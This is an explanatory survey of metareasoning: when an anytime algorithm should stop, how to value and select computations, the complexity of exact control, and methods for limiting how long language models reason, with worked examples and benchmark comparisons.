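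Checking may also take computation, since the agent has to work out how good its current answer is. In the full version of the program, the agent chooses at each point how much longer to run the algorithm and whether to check at the end of that time or act without checking. The table shows the planner's options before it runs any check.

| Cost per second | Act now | Run 2 s without checking | Check after 1 s |
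|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.400 | 0.492 | 0.498 |
| 0.10 | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.428 |

At the lower time penalty, the check adds only 0.006, so if checking carries a penalty of 0.01, the agent should run the planner for 2 seconds without checking. At the higher time penalty, checking is worthwhile if its own penalty is below 0.028, because the agent can avoid another second of planning when the planner has found nothing.

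When checks use no resources, the work grows with the number of time steps multiplied by the square of the number of quality levels. With 20 levels and 100 steps, the designer adds up about 40,000 terms in advance, and the agent only looks up the result.

The program assumes that further progress depends only on the quality of the current answer and that the agent can observe that quality. Hansen and Zilberstein show that quality can be hard to observe because the agent doesn't know the best possible answer while it is still searching. In a delivery problem, a tour of length 260 is nearly perfect if the shortest tour is 250, but very poor if the shortest is 100. The agent can instead measure quality by the gap between its answer and a bound on the best one, such as the lowest f on the open list in A*.

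### Predicting progress from the current run

To build a profile detailed enough for the dynamic program, a designer may have to solve more than a thousand problems to completion. A change to the algorithm means starting again. In 2018, Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, proposed predicting progress from the run itself. About every tenth of a second, their monitor does the following:

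1. It adds the quality of the current answer to a list.
2. It fits a curve to the list, using a function that rises steeply and then flattens, such as a logarithm.
3. It extends the curve into the future and subtracts the cost of time.
4. It stops the algorithm if no point on the extended curve has a higher net value than the current answer.

Svegliato and colleagues tested this look-ahead rule and a myopic version, which considers only the next step, against Hansen and Zilberstein's two rules, which used profiles compiled beforehand. Each result is an average over 50 problems. The figures for the tours are percentages of utility lost, so lower is better. Those for the robot maps are utilities, so higher is better.

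| Task | Look-ahead, predicted during the run | Look-ahead, compiled profile | Myopic, predicted during the run | Myopic, compiled profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tours of 50 to 90 cities | 1.1–1.6% | 1.8–3.7% | 14–37% | 34–57% |
| Robot in an office | 88 | 79 | 86 | 44 |
| Robot in a small mine | 88 | 56 | 87 | 53 |
| Robot in a large mine | 87 | 71 | 85 | 66 |

Prediction during the run also did better on job scheduling and on assigning facilities to sites, where its lead with the look-ahead rule was 1 to 7 per cent. The myopic version did badly on tours because the tour-improving program often made little progress for stretches. On the robot maps, where the path planner had diminishing returns, the myopic version did nearly as well as the look-ahead version, as expected from Hansen and Zilberstein's theorem.

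The longer the path planner ran, the less likely its route was to hit an obstacle. Svegliato and colleagues also tried the look-ahead monitor on a real robot. The robot drove a dangerous route between boxes when the penalty for delay was high, but planned for longer and went round them when it was low.

Hansen and Zilberstein's policy is optimal only if its profile exactly describes the actual run. Svegliato and colleagues attribute its losses to differences between problems, the profile's coarse steps of time and quality, and changes in processor speed and memory. Their own predictions were off by up to 21 per cent at the start of a tour problem and by less than 7 per cent at the end.

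The experiments are good evidence that predicting from the current run works better than relying on a compiled profile. They did not include a well-tuned fixed time allotment, so it is unclear how much monitoring itself helped. The planner and the monitor also ran in parallel, but on a robot with a single processor, fitting the curves would slow the planner down. The method also depends on the shape of the curve. If a planner makes no progress for 4 seconds and then improves quickly, a curve fitted to the first second stays flat and the monitor stops the planner too early. Records from earlier problems would have revealed the later improvement.

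### When monitoring repays its cost

A fixed allotment of time works well if the algorithm makes similar progress on every problem and the urgency does not change. A designer can test this on recorded runs by comparing the average net value from the best single stopping time with the average from stopping each run at its own best time, chosen in hindsight. The difference is the most that monitoring could gain on those problems.

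Suppose quality rises twice as fast as in the original profile on half the problems and half as fast on the rest, and each second of delay lowers net value by 0.05. The best single stopping time is then 4.3 seconds, which gives an average net value of 0.61. Choosing the stopping time for each problem with perfect hindsight would raise the average to 0.64. Only 0.6 seconds of delay would cancel this gain of about 0.03. If the monitor checked every tenth of a second and each check delayed the planner by 10 milliseconds, the checks would cancel about three-quarters of the gain. The rest would be hard to obtain because a real monitor cannot detect the slow problems immediately.

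Monitoring helps much more if some problems have no solution. Suppose half the problems follow the original profile and the other half are unsolvable, so their quality stays at zero. The best fixed allotment is 3.2 seconds, for an average net value of 0.24. After half a second, the solvable problems have already reached a quality of 0.22, so an agent that checks then can abandon the unsolvable ones and continue the others to 4.6 seconds. This raises the average to 0.32. The agent needs only one check per problem, so monitoring would still help even if a check took a full second.

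Giving up early also frees the processor for other tasks. Hansen and Cohen (1992) note in *Monitoring Tasks with Deadlines* that this is why schedulers in real-time operating systems monitor tasks and abort any that are going to miss their deadlines. At the time, designers had no principled way to build the best rule for predicting a missed deadline. Phoenix, a planner that fought simulated forest fires, relied on limits that its designers set by hand and adjusted by trial and error.

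## Deciding which computation to run next

An agent that runs a single algorithm needs only a stopping rule, but many agents also have to choose what to compute. A chess program chooses which move to search more deeply, and a delivery robot with three possible routes chooses which one to simulate. In the late 1980s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each computation as an action with its own utility.

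### The value of a computation

The agent has a current best action, α, and can either perform it now or run a computation S first. Schut and Wooldridge set out Russell and Wefald's derivation, which goes roughly as follows:

1. The net value of S is the utility of the agent's situation after S, minus the utility of performing α now.
2. If the agent acts straight after S, its situation is worth as much as the action it then prefers, performed late.
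3. If delay lowers the utility of every action equally, the agent can subtract a single time cost, TC(S), which depends only on how long S takes.
4. The agent does not know in advance what S will show, so it averages over the possible results.

This gives

V(S) = E[max(u₁, …, u_n)] − E[u_α] − TC(S)

Here u₁ to u_n are the agent's utility estimates for its n actions after running S, and u_α is the new estimate for the action it currently prefers. The agent runs the computation with the highest V, then repeats the comparison. When no computation has a positive V, it acts.

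Suppose action A is worth 10, and action B is worth either 14 or 2 with equal probability. B is worth 8 on average, so without further computation the agent chooses A. If it first computes B's value, it takes B when B is worth 14 and A otherwise, for an average of 12. The computation raises the average by 2, so it is worth running if the resources it uses are worth less than 2.

A computation has value only if it may change the agent's choice. If B were equally likely to be worth 9 or 7, its average would still be 8, but finding out which would gain nothing because the agent would take A either way. If B were equally likely to be worth 14 or 2 and A were worth 13, finding out B's value would gain 0.5 on average, because half the time the agent would switch to B and gain 1.

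The third step of the derivation can fail. If a corridor door closes at five o'clock, a minute's delay may ruin the corridor route but barely affect the lobby route. The agent then has to work out separately how much delay reduces the value of each action.

### Looking one computation ahead

The formula assumes that the agent acts as soon as S finishes. In practice, the result of one computation may lead the agent to run another. An exact value would have to account for every sequence of computations that might follow, each weighted by its probability.

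Russell and Wefald avoided this calculation with two simplifications. Under the meta-greedy assumption, the agent compares single computations instead of whole sequences. Under the single-step assumption, it values each computation as if it were going to act immediately afterwards. Together, the assumptions give a myopic rule like the one for stopping an anytime algorithm. An agent could drop the single-step assumption and still be meta-greedy if it compared single computations but took into account the further computations each might lead to.

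The rule fails when no single computation can change the choice but several together can. Suppose A is still worth 10, but B is the sum of two parts, each worth 5.5 or 2.5 with equal probability. The agent can check one part at a time. If it finds that one part is worth 5.5, its estimate of B rises only to 5.5 + 4 = 9.5, which is below 10. Checking both parts could show that B is worth 11, but no single check can change the choice, so a myopic agent picks A at once, even if checks take almost no time.

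Checking both parts can be worthwhile. With probability 1/4 both are high, so B is worth 11 and the agent gains 1 by switching to it. The average gain is 0.25. If the first part is low, B cannot exceed 8 and the agent can stop, so it makes 1.5 checks on average. The plan is worthwhile if each check reduces the agent's utility by less than 0.25/1.5, or about 0.17.

Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that the single-step assumption does not hold in general, but they used it in an Othello program that chose search steps in order of estimated value. The program soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, the standard method for such games, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs judged positions with the same formula, so the advantage came from better choices of which positions to examine.

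### Computations as a sequence of decisions

To value whole sequences, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, described the choice of computations as a Markov decision process. This is a standard model of repeated decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Their metalevel version has four parts:

- The states are what the agent has learned from the computations it has run so far.
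- The actions are the computations it could run next, plus stopping.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each result of a computation.
- The rewards are −c for each computation and, on stopping, the expected utility of the action that then looks best.

If μ_i is the expected utility of action i when the agent stops and N is the number of computations it has run, the agent should maximise

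E[max(μ₁, …, μ_k) − cN]

The two-part example has few enough states to solve by working backwards. The table shows the values if each check costs 0.1.

| What the agent knows about B | Value of acting now | Value of checking a part |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the probabilities | 10 | 10.1 |
| One part is high | 10 | 10.4 |
| One part is low | 10 | 9.9 |

The agent should check one part, then check the other only if the first is high.

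Hay and colleagues prove that wherever the myopic rule favours another computation, so does the best policy, but the rule may stop too early. Stopping is certainly right if the rule would also stop in every state the agent could reach by computing further, as in Hansen and Zilberstein's theorem on anytime algorithms. The example does not meet this condition because the rule favours a second check once the agent has found one high part.

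They also prove that the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information (knowing the true worth of every action) divided by c. In the example, perfect information is worth 0.25, so the limit is 2.5 checks, and the best policy makes 1.5 on average.

On a particular occasion, however, the best policy can lose more utility to computation than perfect information would add. Suppose success is worth 1, A succeeds half the time, and B succeeds either one time in three or two times in three, with equal probability. Knowing B's true rate would be worth 1/12. If each simulation of B reduces utility by 0.001, 84 simulations reduce it by more than that. But if the agent has seen 42 successes and 42 failures, it believes what it believed at the start. Simulating was worthwhile then, so it still is. Whenever successes and failures are tied, the next two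 simulations produce another tie with probability 4/9. (Hay and colleagues print 1/3, but success then failure has probability 2/9, and so does the reverse order.) The number of simulations therefore has no upper limit, although very long runs are extremely unlikely.

### How simulating differs from gambling

Choosing what to simulate resembles the bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. In 2006, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári used a bandit algorithm to decide which moves a game program should simulate. Their method, UCT, became the core of MoGo, a successful program for playing Go.

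Hay and colleagues argue that the resemblance between choosing simulations and playing bandit machines is misleading. A gambler loses money by trying a poor machine, but simulating a bad move usually takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Bandit algorithms therefore avoid options with low estimates more than a simulating agent should. If A is known to be worth 10 and B is worth either 14 or 2, only computation about B is useful, even though B looks worse. Bandit algorithms also have no rule for when to stop simulating and act, because their designers intended them for endless series of trials.

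In the classic bandit problem, with independent machines and payouts that lose value at a constant rate over time, the gambler can give each machine a score based on its own record and play the one with the highest score. Hay and colleagues show by example that no such scores exist for choosing computations. One option is worth 1.5 or −1.5, another is worth 1.75 or 0.25, and each value is equally likely. Finding out either costs 0.2. There is also a third option of known value. Working backwards gives these values:

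| Known option | Act now | Check the 1.5 or −1.5 option first | Check the 1.75 or 0.25 option first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Worth 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

Raising the value of the known option reverses the order in which the agent should check the other two, even though those two have not changed. A score based only on each option's own record could not produce this reversal.

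Since the exact problem is usually too large to solve, Hay and colleagues proposed a "blinkered" policy. For each action, the agent works out the best series of computations about that action alone, while holding the value of the best alternative fixed. This solves the two-part example exactly because both checks concern B, but it works only if each computation informs the agent about a single action. In a test with 25 options and a wide range of penalties for computation, the blinkered policy beat all the others by a clear margin. The myopic policy stopped improving as the penalty for each simulation fell, because it soon reached a point where no single result could change its choice.

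For Go, Hay and colleagues used a cruder method that needs no prior probabilities. It calculates an upper bound on how much the choice could improve with more simulations of a move, and stops when the bound falls below a threshold. The program saves any unused simulations for later moves. They tested a program that used this method to choose its next move and UCT deeper in the search. On a 9×9 board, it won 64 per cent of its games against plain UCT when each had 10,000 simulations per move. The advantage was smaller with fewer or more simulations. The opponent was strong but not the most powerful version of its program, and Hay and colleagues had set the threshold by trying several values against it.

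### Learning which computations pay

Another approach is to learn in advance a formula for the value of a computation. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) starts from two quantities that are easier to calculate. The myopic value of information is the gain from running one computation and then acting, before subtracting the penalty for running it. This usually underestimates the true gain because it leaves out later computations. The value of perfect information is usually too high, since the agent will rarely learn everything. If more computation never makes decisions worse on average, the true gain lies between the two.

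Their method estimates the value of a computation as

w₁ × (myopic value) + w₂ × (value of perfect information) + w₃ × (value of perfect information about the relevant facts only) − w₄ × (cost)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The weight w₄ is at least 1, since one computation may lead to others that also carry a penalty. A search program tries different weights on simulated problems and keeps those with the best average result after subtracting the penalty for computation.

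In the two-part example, the myopic value of a first check is 0 and perfect information is worth 0.25. If w₂ and w₃ add up to 2/3 and w₄ is 1, the formula favours a first check whenever the penalty for checking is less than 0.17, which is the correct limit. After a low part, perfect information is worth nothing, and the formula correctly favours stopping.

Callaway and colleagues tested the method on choices among two to five options, with at most 24 simulations, and on planning a path through a branching tree with two to six levels. The table gives average rewards minus the penalty for computation. For the trees, the rewards are per move and the blinkered policy is adapted to planning.

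| Policy | Choosing an option | Planning a path |
|---|---|---|
| Learned formula | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Always computing as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.74 |
| Best possible | 0.660 | Too slow to compute for the larger trees |

On trees with two or three levels, where the best policy can be computed, the learned formula earned 98.4 per cent as much as that policy. A neural network trained on the option problems with a standard learning algorithm scored only 0.58, although it had more than five times as many practice problems. The search program had only a few numbers to learn because the formula's quantities were built in.

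In a more realistic test, an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits hard. A supercomputer can simulate the tornado's effect on one city at a time.

The myopic rule would do badly here. At the start, each city has a 10 per cent chance of serious damage, so staying has an expected cost of 2 and the manager would evacuate. One reassuring simulation lowers the risk to 5 per cent, where staying and evacuating have the same expected cost. A single simulation therefore has a myopic value of zero. Two reassuring simulations lower the expected cost of staying to 0.67. This happens with probability 0.855, so running two simulations saves 0.285 on average.

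Callaway and colleagues included their method's own running time when they evaluated it. Choosing a simulation took 1 to 3 milliseconds, which they rounded up to 3.6 seconds, while each simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Metareasoning therefore took the place of at most one simulation, and the method made better decisions than dividing simulations evenly among the cities. The benefit was larger with 30 cities than with 10. Dividing simulations evenly is a weak baseline, however, because it runs as many for a city whose fate is already clear as for one whose fate is in doubt. They also did not count the time spent on training.

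The method requires an accurate model of what each computation will do. The time needed to calculate the value of perfect information exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknown facts, so large problems require approximating that value too.

### How hard exact control is

*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, examines how much computation it takes to choose computations perfectly when the total time is limited. It analyses three problems that most metareasoning systems have to solve in some form.

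| What the agent has to decide | Difficulty | Conditions under which the result still holds |
|---|---|---|
| How to divide time between planners working on separate problems | NP-complete | The agent knows exactly how each planner will progress |
| Which of several options to evaluate next, before choosing one | NP-hard | Each option allows at most one test, with two possible results |
| Which test to run next to identify the state of the world | PSPACE-hard | Every state is equally likely |

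An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose proposed solutions a program can check quickly. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem that a program can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Identifying the state remains NP-hard if each state allows only one answer to each test.

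Conitzer and Sandholm illustrate how to divide computing time with a newspaper company that plans delivery routes in three cities overnight. With five hours of computing, the company saves the most by spending three on the first city and two on the second. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city, whose planner produces its large saving only at the end. Because one extra hour changes the whole allocation, the company cannot build a good schedule by adding an hour at a time. This problem does not arise when every planner has diminishing returns, and Boddy and Dean's procedure then finds the best schedule quickly.

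Even without diminishing returns, the problem is manageable if time is divided into a small number of equal steps. A program can add one planner at a time and work out the best total for each possible number of steps. For 10 planners and 100 steps, this takes about 50,000 additions.

In the example for evaluating options, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper, or not dig at all. It has 5 units of time for tests, of which the silver test takes 3 and the others take 2 each. Its best policy is to test for silver first. If there is silver, it should test for gold next, since the copper test could no longer change its choice. If there is no silver, it should test for copper. The number of such conditional policies grows very rapidly with the number of sites.

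In the last problem, a robot has reached a gap in the floor that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is inside a building, because only that test can identify the gap on its own. If it has time for two, it should first drop an object and listen for the impact, even though that test alone can never identify the gap. The myopic rule fails in cases like this because it judges each computation as if it were the last.

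Conitzer and Sandholm's results concern perfect choices in the worst case, so a fast method may still choose well on most problems. They do not present these results as an argument against metareasoning.

### Choosing between planning and acting

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, Kolobov and colleagues, 2015) studies an agent with one planner. At each step, the agent decides whether to run the planner a little longer or take the action the planner currently recommends. The paper proves that finding the best policy for this choice takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to completion.

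This does not contradict Conitzer and Sandholm, because the agent chooses only when to run its planner, not which of many computations to run. The comparison is also with the planner's own running time, which may already be too long. Lin and colleagues therefore call exact control impractical, since it takes appreciably longer than solving the original problem. Building the decision process may even require running the planner to the end, which would leave nothing to decide. The agent would also have to decide how much time to give this extra work, which brings back the regress of deciding how to decide.

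Their practical method uses a planner that keeps an upper bound on the expected cost of each action and recommends the action with the lowest bound. The controller assumes that in the next planning cycle every bound will fall by the same fraction, between 0 and 1, of its last drop. Suppose the bounds for two routes are 100 and 104 seconds, and the last cycle lowered them by 2 and 10. If the fraction is above one half, the second route's bound will fall below the first's. If all fractions in that range are equally likely, another cycle saves 1 second on average, so the robot should plan further only if the cycle takes less than a second.

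Lin and colleagues tested this on a grid of 10,000 cells, where winds sped up or slowed down the agent and the agent stayed in place while it planned. The controller did better than both planning for the best fixed amount at the start and planning with the best fixed probability at each step, under every penalty for planning and acting they tried. These are strong baselines, since a designer would not know the best fixed setting in advance. The penalty for a planning cycle was fixed and did not depend on how long the controller itself took.

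The controller did poorly on a grid where wind blew the agent away from its goal while it planned. The best policy there was to plan very little, and planning for one to three cycles at the start was nearly optimal. But the controller could not estimate the value of planning in a cell until it had a record of recent progress there. Each time the wind carried the agent to a new cell, the controller had to plan again, and meanwhile the wind carried the agent further from its goal.

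### Is cheap control good enough?

Approximate metareasoning can be worthwhile despite the hardness results, because it only has to save more computation than it uses. The Othello program and the tornado planner meet that condition because one search step or simulation takes far longer than choosing it. If a tornado simulation took 3 milliseconds and choosing it took another 3, metareasoning would halve the number of simulations, and the chosen ones would have to be much more informative to compensate.

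More elaborate control can also be worse. Lin and colleagues tried predicting progress several planning cycles ahead, which should have corrected their method's short-sightedness, but the prediction errors accumulated and the agent performed poorly. Looking ahead helps in the two-part example because the agent knows the exact probabilities, but a controller that can only estimate its planner's progress may do better by looking less far ahead.

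The weakness of this defence is that a controller can use little computation and still stop at the wrong time. The myopic policy in Callaway and colleagues' tests needed little computation, but on the planning problems it earned about a fifth less than the learned formula. A designer can check for this fault by forcing the agent to run two or three more computations on a sample of problems where it wanted to stop. If the extra computations often improve its choice by enough to justify running them, the controller is stopping too early.

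### A few fixed modes

An agent can also switch between a few fixed ways of reasoning instead of choosing individual computations. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, asked how many such modes an agent should have, in order to explain the popular theory that people have two systems of thought, one fast and error-prone, the other slow and accurate. More modes let an agent match its effort to the problem more closely, but choosing between them takes time.

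Suppose a robot makes equal numbers of short, middling and long trips. The table gives the total time in seconds, including the search.

| Trip | Quick search (1 s) | Medium search (10 s) | Thorough search (40 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 | 68 | 97 |
| Middling | 196 | 190 | 200 |
| Long | 600 | 560 | 530 |

With only one mode, the robot should always use the medium search, which averages 273 seconds. With the quick and thorough searches, it averages 262 seconds plus the time it takes to choose between them. With all three, it averages 260 seconds plus the choosing time. Suppose recognising a long trip takes 1 second and sorting trips into all three kinds takes 4. The total is then 263 seconds with two modes and 264 with three, so two modes are best. If the robot could sort the trips in 2 seconds, three modes would be best. If every trip were long, it would need only the thorough search.

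Milli and colleagues studied both a single choice between two options and planning over many steps. In both cases, the best number of modes of thinking depended on how much the agent's problems varied and how much computation it took to choose between modes. Where two modes were best, one was fast but error-prone and the other slow but accurate. In a later paper, *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories* (2021), they found a plausible range of conditions in which the fast mode should involve no deliberation.

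These results come from model agents, so they show that having two modes can be efficient, but not that people evolved two modes for that reason. They also imply that a designer gains from adding a mode only if the agent can quickly recognise the problems that need it.

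## Setting how long a language model reasons

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many current models work through a problem in text, called a reasoning trace, before answering. Each token takes computation, so the length of the trace is a rough measure of how much the model deliberates. A designer can treat the trace somewhat like an anytime algorithm, because a program can insert an end-of-reasoning marker at any point and the model then answers from the reasoning it has generated so far.

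Token counts are a poor guide to time and money. *Grok 4.6 (high)とClaude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, a Japanese-language comparison page from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, gives averages per task. Claude Sonnet 5 generated more reasoning tokens than Grok 4.6 (28,000 versus 19,000) but finished sooner (434 seconds versus 680). The cost was nearly the same, at $1.79 for Claude and $1.86 for Grok. A designer who cares about delay should therefore measure seconds as well as tokens.

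### Five ways to control the length

| Control | What sets the length of the reasoning | What the control cannot take into account |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | A token limit chosen in advance | Differences between questions |
| Effort level | The user's choice, such as low or high | How much this question would gain from another level |
| Router | The question, before any reasoning | Anything that emerges during the reasoning |
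| Stopping rule | Signs during the reasoning that the answer has settled | Whether the settled answer is correct |
| Training with a length penalty | Habits learned from practice questions | How much this user would pay for a better answer |

Developers offer the first two controls directly. Alibaba's Qwen3 lets the user set a thinking budget in tokens, and Grok 4.6 has four effort levels, from low to extra high. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) notes that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 also let users set the budget. It also describes routers, which send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a larger model. A router can also switch between modes of one model, but both kinds of router must choose before the model has started work on the question.

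The baseline for these controls, as for other adaptive agents, is a well-chosen fixed policy, here a fixed reasoning budget. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) uses a fixed budget whose length keeps risk within a set limit.

### Helping on average, helping here and being worth the cost

Longer reasoning can raise average accuracy without helping on a particular question, and it can help on that question without being worth its cost. Suppose a correct answer is worth 20 cents and long reasoning costs 3 cents more than short reasoning. A service receives equal numbers of three kinds of question:

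| Question | Correct after short reasoning | Correct after long reasoning | Value of the gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 99% | 0.2 cents | −2.8 cents |
| Middling | 50% | 85% | 7.0 cents | +4.0 cents |
| Nearly hopeless | 3% | 5% | 0.4 cents | −2.6 cents |
| Average | 50.3% | 63% | 2.5 cents | −0.5 cents |

On a benchmark of these questions, long reasoning would raise accuracy by nearly 13 percentage points, but using it on every question would lose the service half a cent per question. Using it only on the middling questions would gain an average of 1.3 cents per question, minus the cost of recognising which questions are middling.

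### What a higher effort level buys

ARC Prize, an organisation that tests models on abstract puzzles, ran Grok 4.6 at all four effort levels. In the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tests, a model has to infer a rule from a few example grids and apply it to a new one. ARC Prize's *Grok 4.6* (2026) gives these scores on puzzles that are not fully public:

| Effort | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.8% | 27.6% |
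| Medium | 87.5% | 61.3% |
| High | 87.0% | 65.1% |
| Extra high | 87.0% | 67.1% |

Moving from low to medium effort more than doubled the score on the harder test. The next two steps up together added less than 6 percentage points on that test and nothing on the easier one. Scores typically level off like this as thinking time increases, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

The results for individual puzzles are less orderly. ARC Prize lists which of 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles Grok solved at each effort level. At extra-high effort, Grok solved nine puzzles that it had failed at high effort, but failed nine that it had solved. It had already solved six of the nine gained puzzles at medium effort, so much of the difference probably comes from chance variation between runs. When a model solves a puzzle that it failed at a lower effort level, a user cannot tell from that one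 run whether the extra reasoning was responsible.

Whether the higher effort level is worth its cost depends on the value of a correct answer. If a solved ARC-AGI-2 puzzle were worth $1, moving from medium to extra-high effort would be worthwhile only if it added less than about 6 cents to the cost of each attempt.

In longer tasks, reasoning may be a small part of the cost. Grok 4.6 costs $6 per million output tokens, so the 19,000 reasoning tokens in Artificial Analysis's average task cost about 11 cents of the task's $1.86 total. Halving them would save about 3 per cent if nothing else changed. Most of the remaining cost is for input, presumably because an agent rereads its files and earlier steps many times. Artificial Analysis's *Grok 4.6* lists 4.55 billion input tokens and 79.9 million output tokens for a full set of tests at extra-high effort.

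These figures describe a superseded model. Artificial Analysis notes that SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, has since released Grok 4.7.

### When more reasoning makes the answer worse

Researchers call it overthinking when a model keeps reasoning after it could have answered correctly. Usually this only wastes tokens, but sometimes the model abandons a correct answer. When accuracy falls steadily as reasoning gets longer, they call it inverse scaling.

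*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) shows that inverse scaling occurs but gives little evidence of how common it is. Models stayed accurate with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic benchmarks, so the researchers built five main tasks designed to bring out the effect. They counted a result as inverse scaling only if the confidence intervals did not overlap and either accuracy fell by more than 2 per cent or the size of the errors rose by a set amount. Performance declined little with longer reasoning on tasks where larger models are known to do worse, so the two problems probably have different causes. The models tested date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may fail on different tasks.

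More recently, in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested five small open models on eight benchmarks. They recorded each model's full reasoning trace, cut it off at various points and had the model answer from there. Once OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had given a correct answer, it was wrong at only 0.8 per cent of later stopping points on competition mathematics, but at 13.3 per cent on graduate-level science questions.

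Those figures exaggerate the harm from overthinking, because a correct answer may be a lucky guess. A model that guessed at random on yes-or-no questions would follow half of its correct answers with a wrong one, even though further reasoning did no harm. To account for this, Nguyen and colleagues ran a second test in which they picked stopping points at random, generated eight answers at each and compared the accuracies with the best-fitting curve that never falls. The average drop in accuracy from an earlier point to a later one was 1.2 percentage points larger than chance would explain. For gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the drop was 3.6 points larger than chance would explain.

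These models therefore do overthink, but only modestly, and their accuracy still rose on average with longer reasoning. Overthinking is a problem for methods that assume a correct answer stays correct as reasoning gets longer. One such method, TALE, uses binary search to look for the smallest sufficient budget. If the model is right at 500 tokens, wrong at 1,000 and right at 2,000, a search that tries 1,000 first will discard every smaller budget, including the 500 tokens that would have been enough.

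### Stopping when the answer looks settled

A stopping rule applies the monitoring of anytime algorithms to a reasoning trace. Most rules work as follows:

1. The program waits for a checkpoint, such as a point where the model turns from one line of reasoning to another.
2. It measures how settled the answer is. It may have the model generate a trial answer, or read the model's internal activity directly.
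3. If the measure passes a threshold, the program inserts the end-of-reasoning marker and the model gives its final answer. Otherwise the reasoning continues from where it was.

The usual measures are the probability the model gives its trial answer, a sudden rise in that probability, the entropy of its next-token predictions (how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens), and agreement between successive trial answers. None of these shows whether the answer is correct. A model that misreads a question may give the same wrong answer with high confidence at every checkpoint.

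Trial answers also use tokens. Suppose a trace has 8,000 tokens and the model gives a trial answer every 400. For a mathematics problem, 20 trial answers of 20 tokens each add 400 tokens, or 5 per cent. A programming answer averages about 600 tokens, so 20 complete trial programs would add 12,000 tokens, more than the whole trace. Cutting each program off after 20 tokens does not help, because the first 20 tokens usually contain only standard opening lines. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues excluded methods that need complete trial answers from their main programming comparison.

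Ten stopping methods were tested on the same recorded traces. The table gives average accuracy on the mathematics and science benchmarks for some of them. DEER uses the model's confidence in a trial answer. PUMA combines a trained detector of redundant steps with a check that the answer is stable and the model is confident in it. TERMINATOR is a trained module that reads the model's internal activity. For the last row, the shortest budget that gave a correct answer was chosen for each question in hindsight.

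| Policy | Gemma 4 E4B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 29.7% | 38.1% | 46.9% | 51.3% | 29.7% |
| Full reasoning | 59.0% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| DEER | 57.3% | 77.3% | 68.6% | 74.0% | 71.5% |
| PUMA | 56.4% | 79.9% | 65.1% | 78.4% | 72.0% |
| CoDE-Stop | 57.1% | 60.1% | 53.2% | 59.0% | 50.4% |
| TERMINATOR | 30.2% | 45.0% | 57.2% | 63.3% | 28.6% |
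| Best budget in hindsight | 70.1% | 89.4% | 86.5% | 89.1% | 85.8% |

CoDE-Stop raises or lowers the confidence it requires to stop as the reasoning trace grows, and also ends reasoning that seems to be deteriorating. *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (2026), which introduced the method, reports that it reduced unnecessary reasoning while maintaining performance. In the later comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, however, it scored more than 20 percentage points below full reasoning on four of the five models. They ran such methods with their default settings, so the most likely explanation is that thresholds that suit one model do not suit another. A designer should expect to set them again for each model.

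To compare savings, Nguyen and colleagues multiply two fractions. The first is the share a method achieves of the accuracy gain between no reasoning and the best budget in hindsight. The second is the number of tokens the best budgets use divided by the number the method uses, including trial answers. A method that achieves 80 per cent of the gain with 2.5 times as many tokens as the best budgets scores 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. With gpt-oss-20b, DEER scored 0.38 on mathematics and science, while a more cautious method kept the full 82.4 per cent accuracy but scored 0.19. With four of the five models, no method scored above 0.15 on programming.

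But the hindsight row is too high a standard, because it counts a question as solved if any budget gave the right answer, even by luck. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guessed at random, independently at each of three budgets, would be right at least once 87.5 per cent of the time. No stopping rule could match that, because picking the right guess would require already having the answer.

On the two benchmarks of factual accuracy, stopping early could be worse than not reasoning at all. Qwen3.5-4B scored 52.4 per cent without reasoning and 56.9 per cent with full reasoning, but 46.5 per cent when DEER stopped its reasoning early. A designer who measures only the ends of the performance profile would miss this dip.

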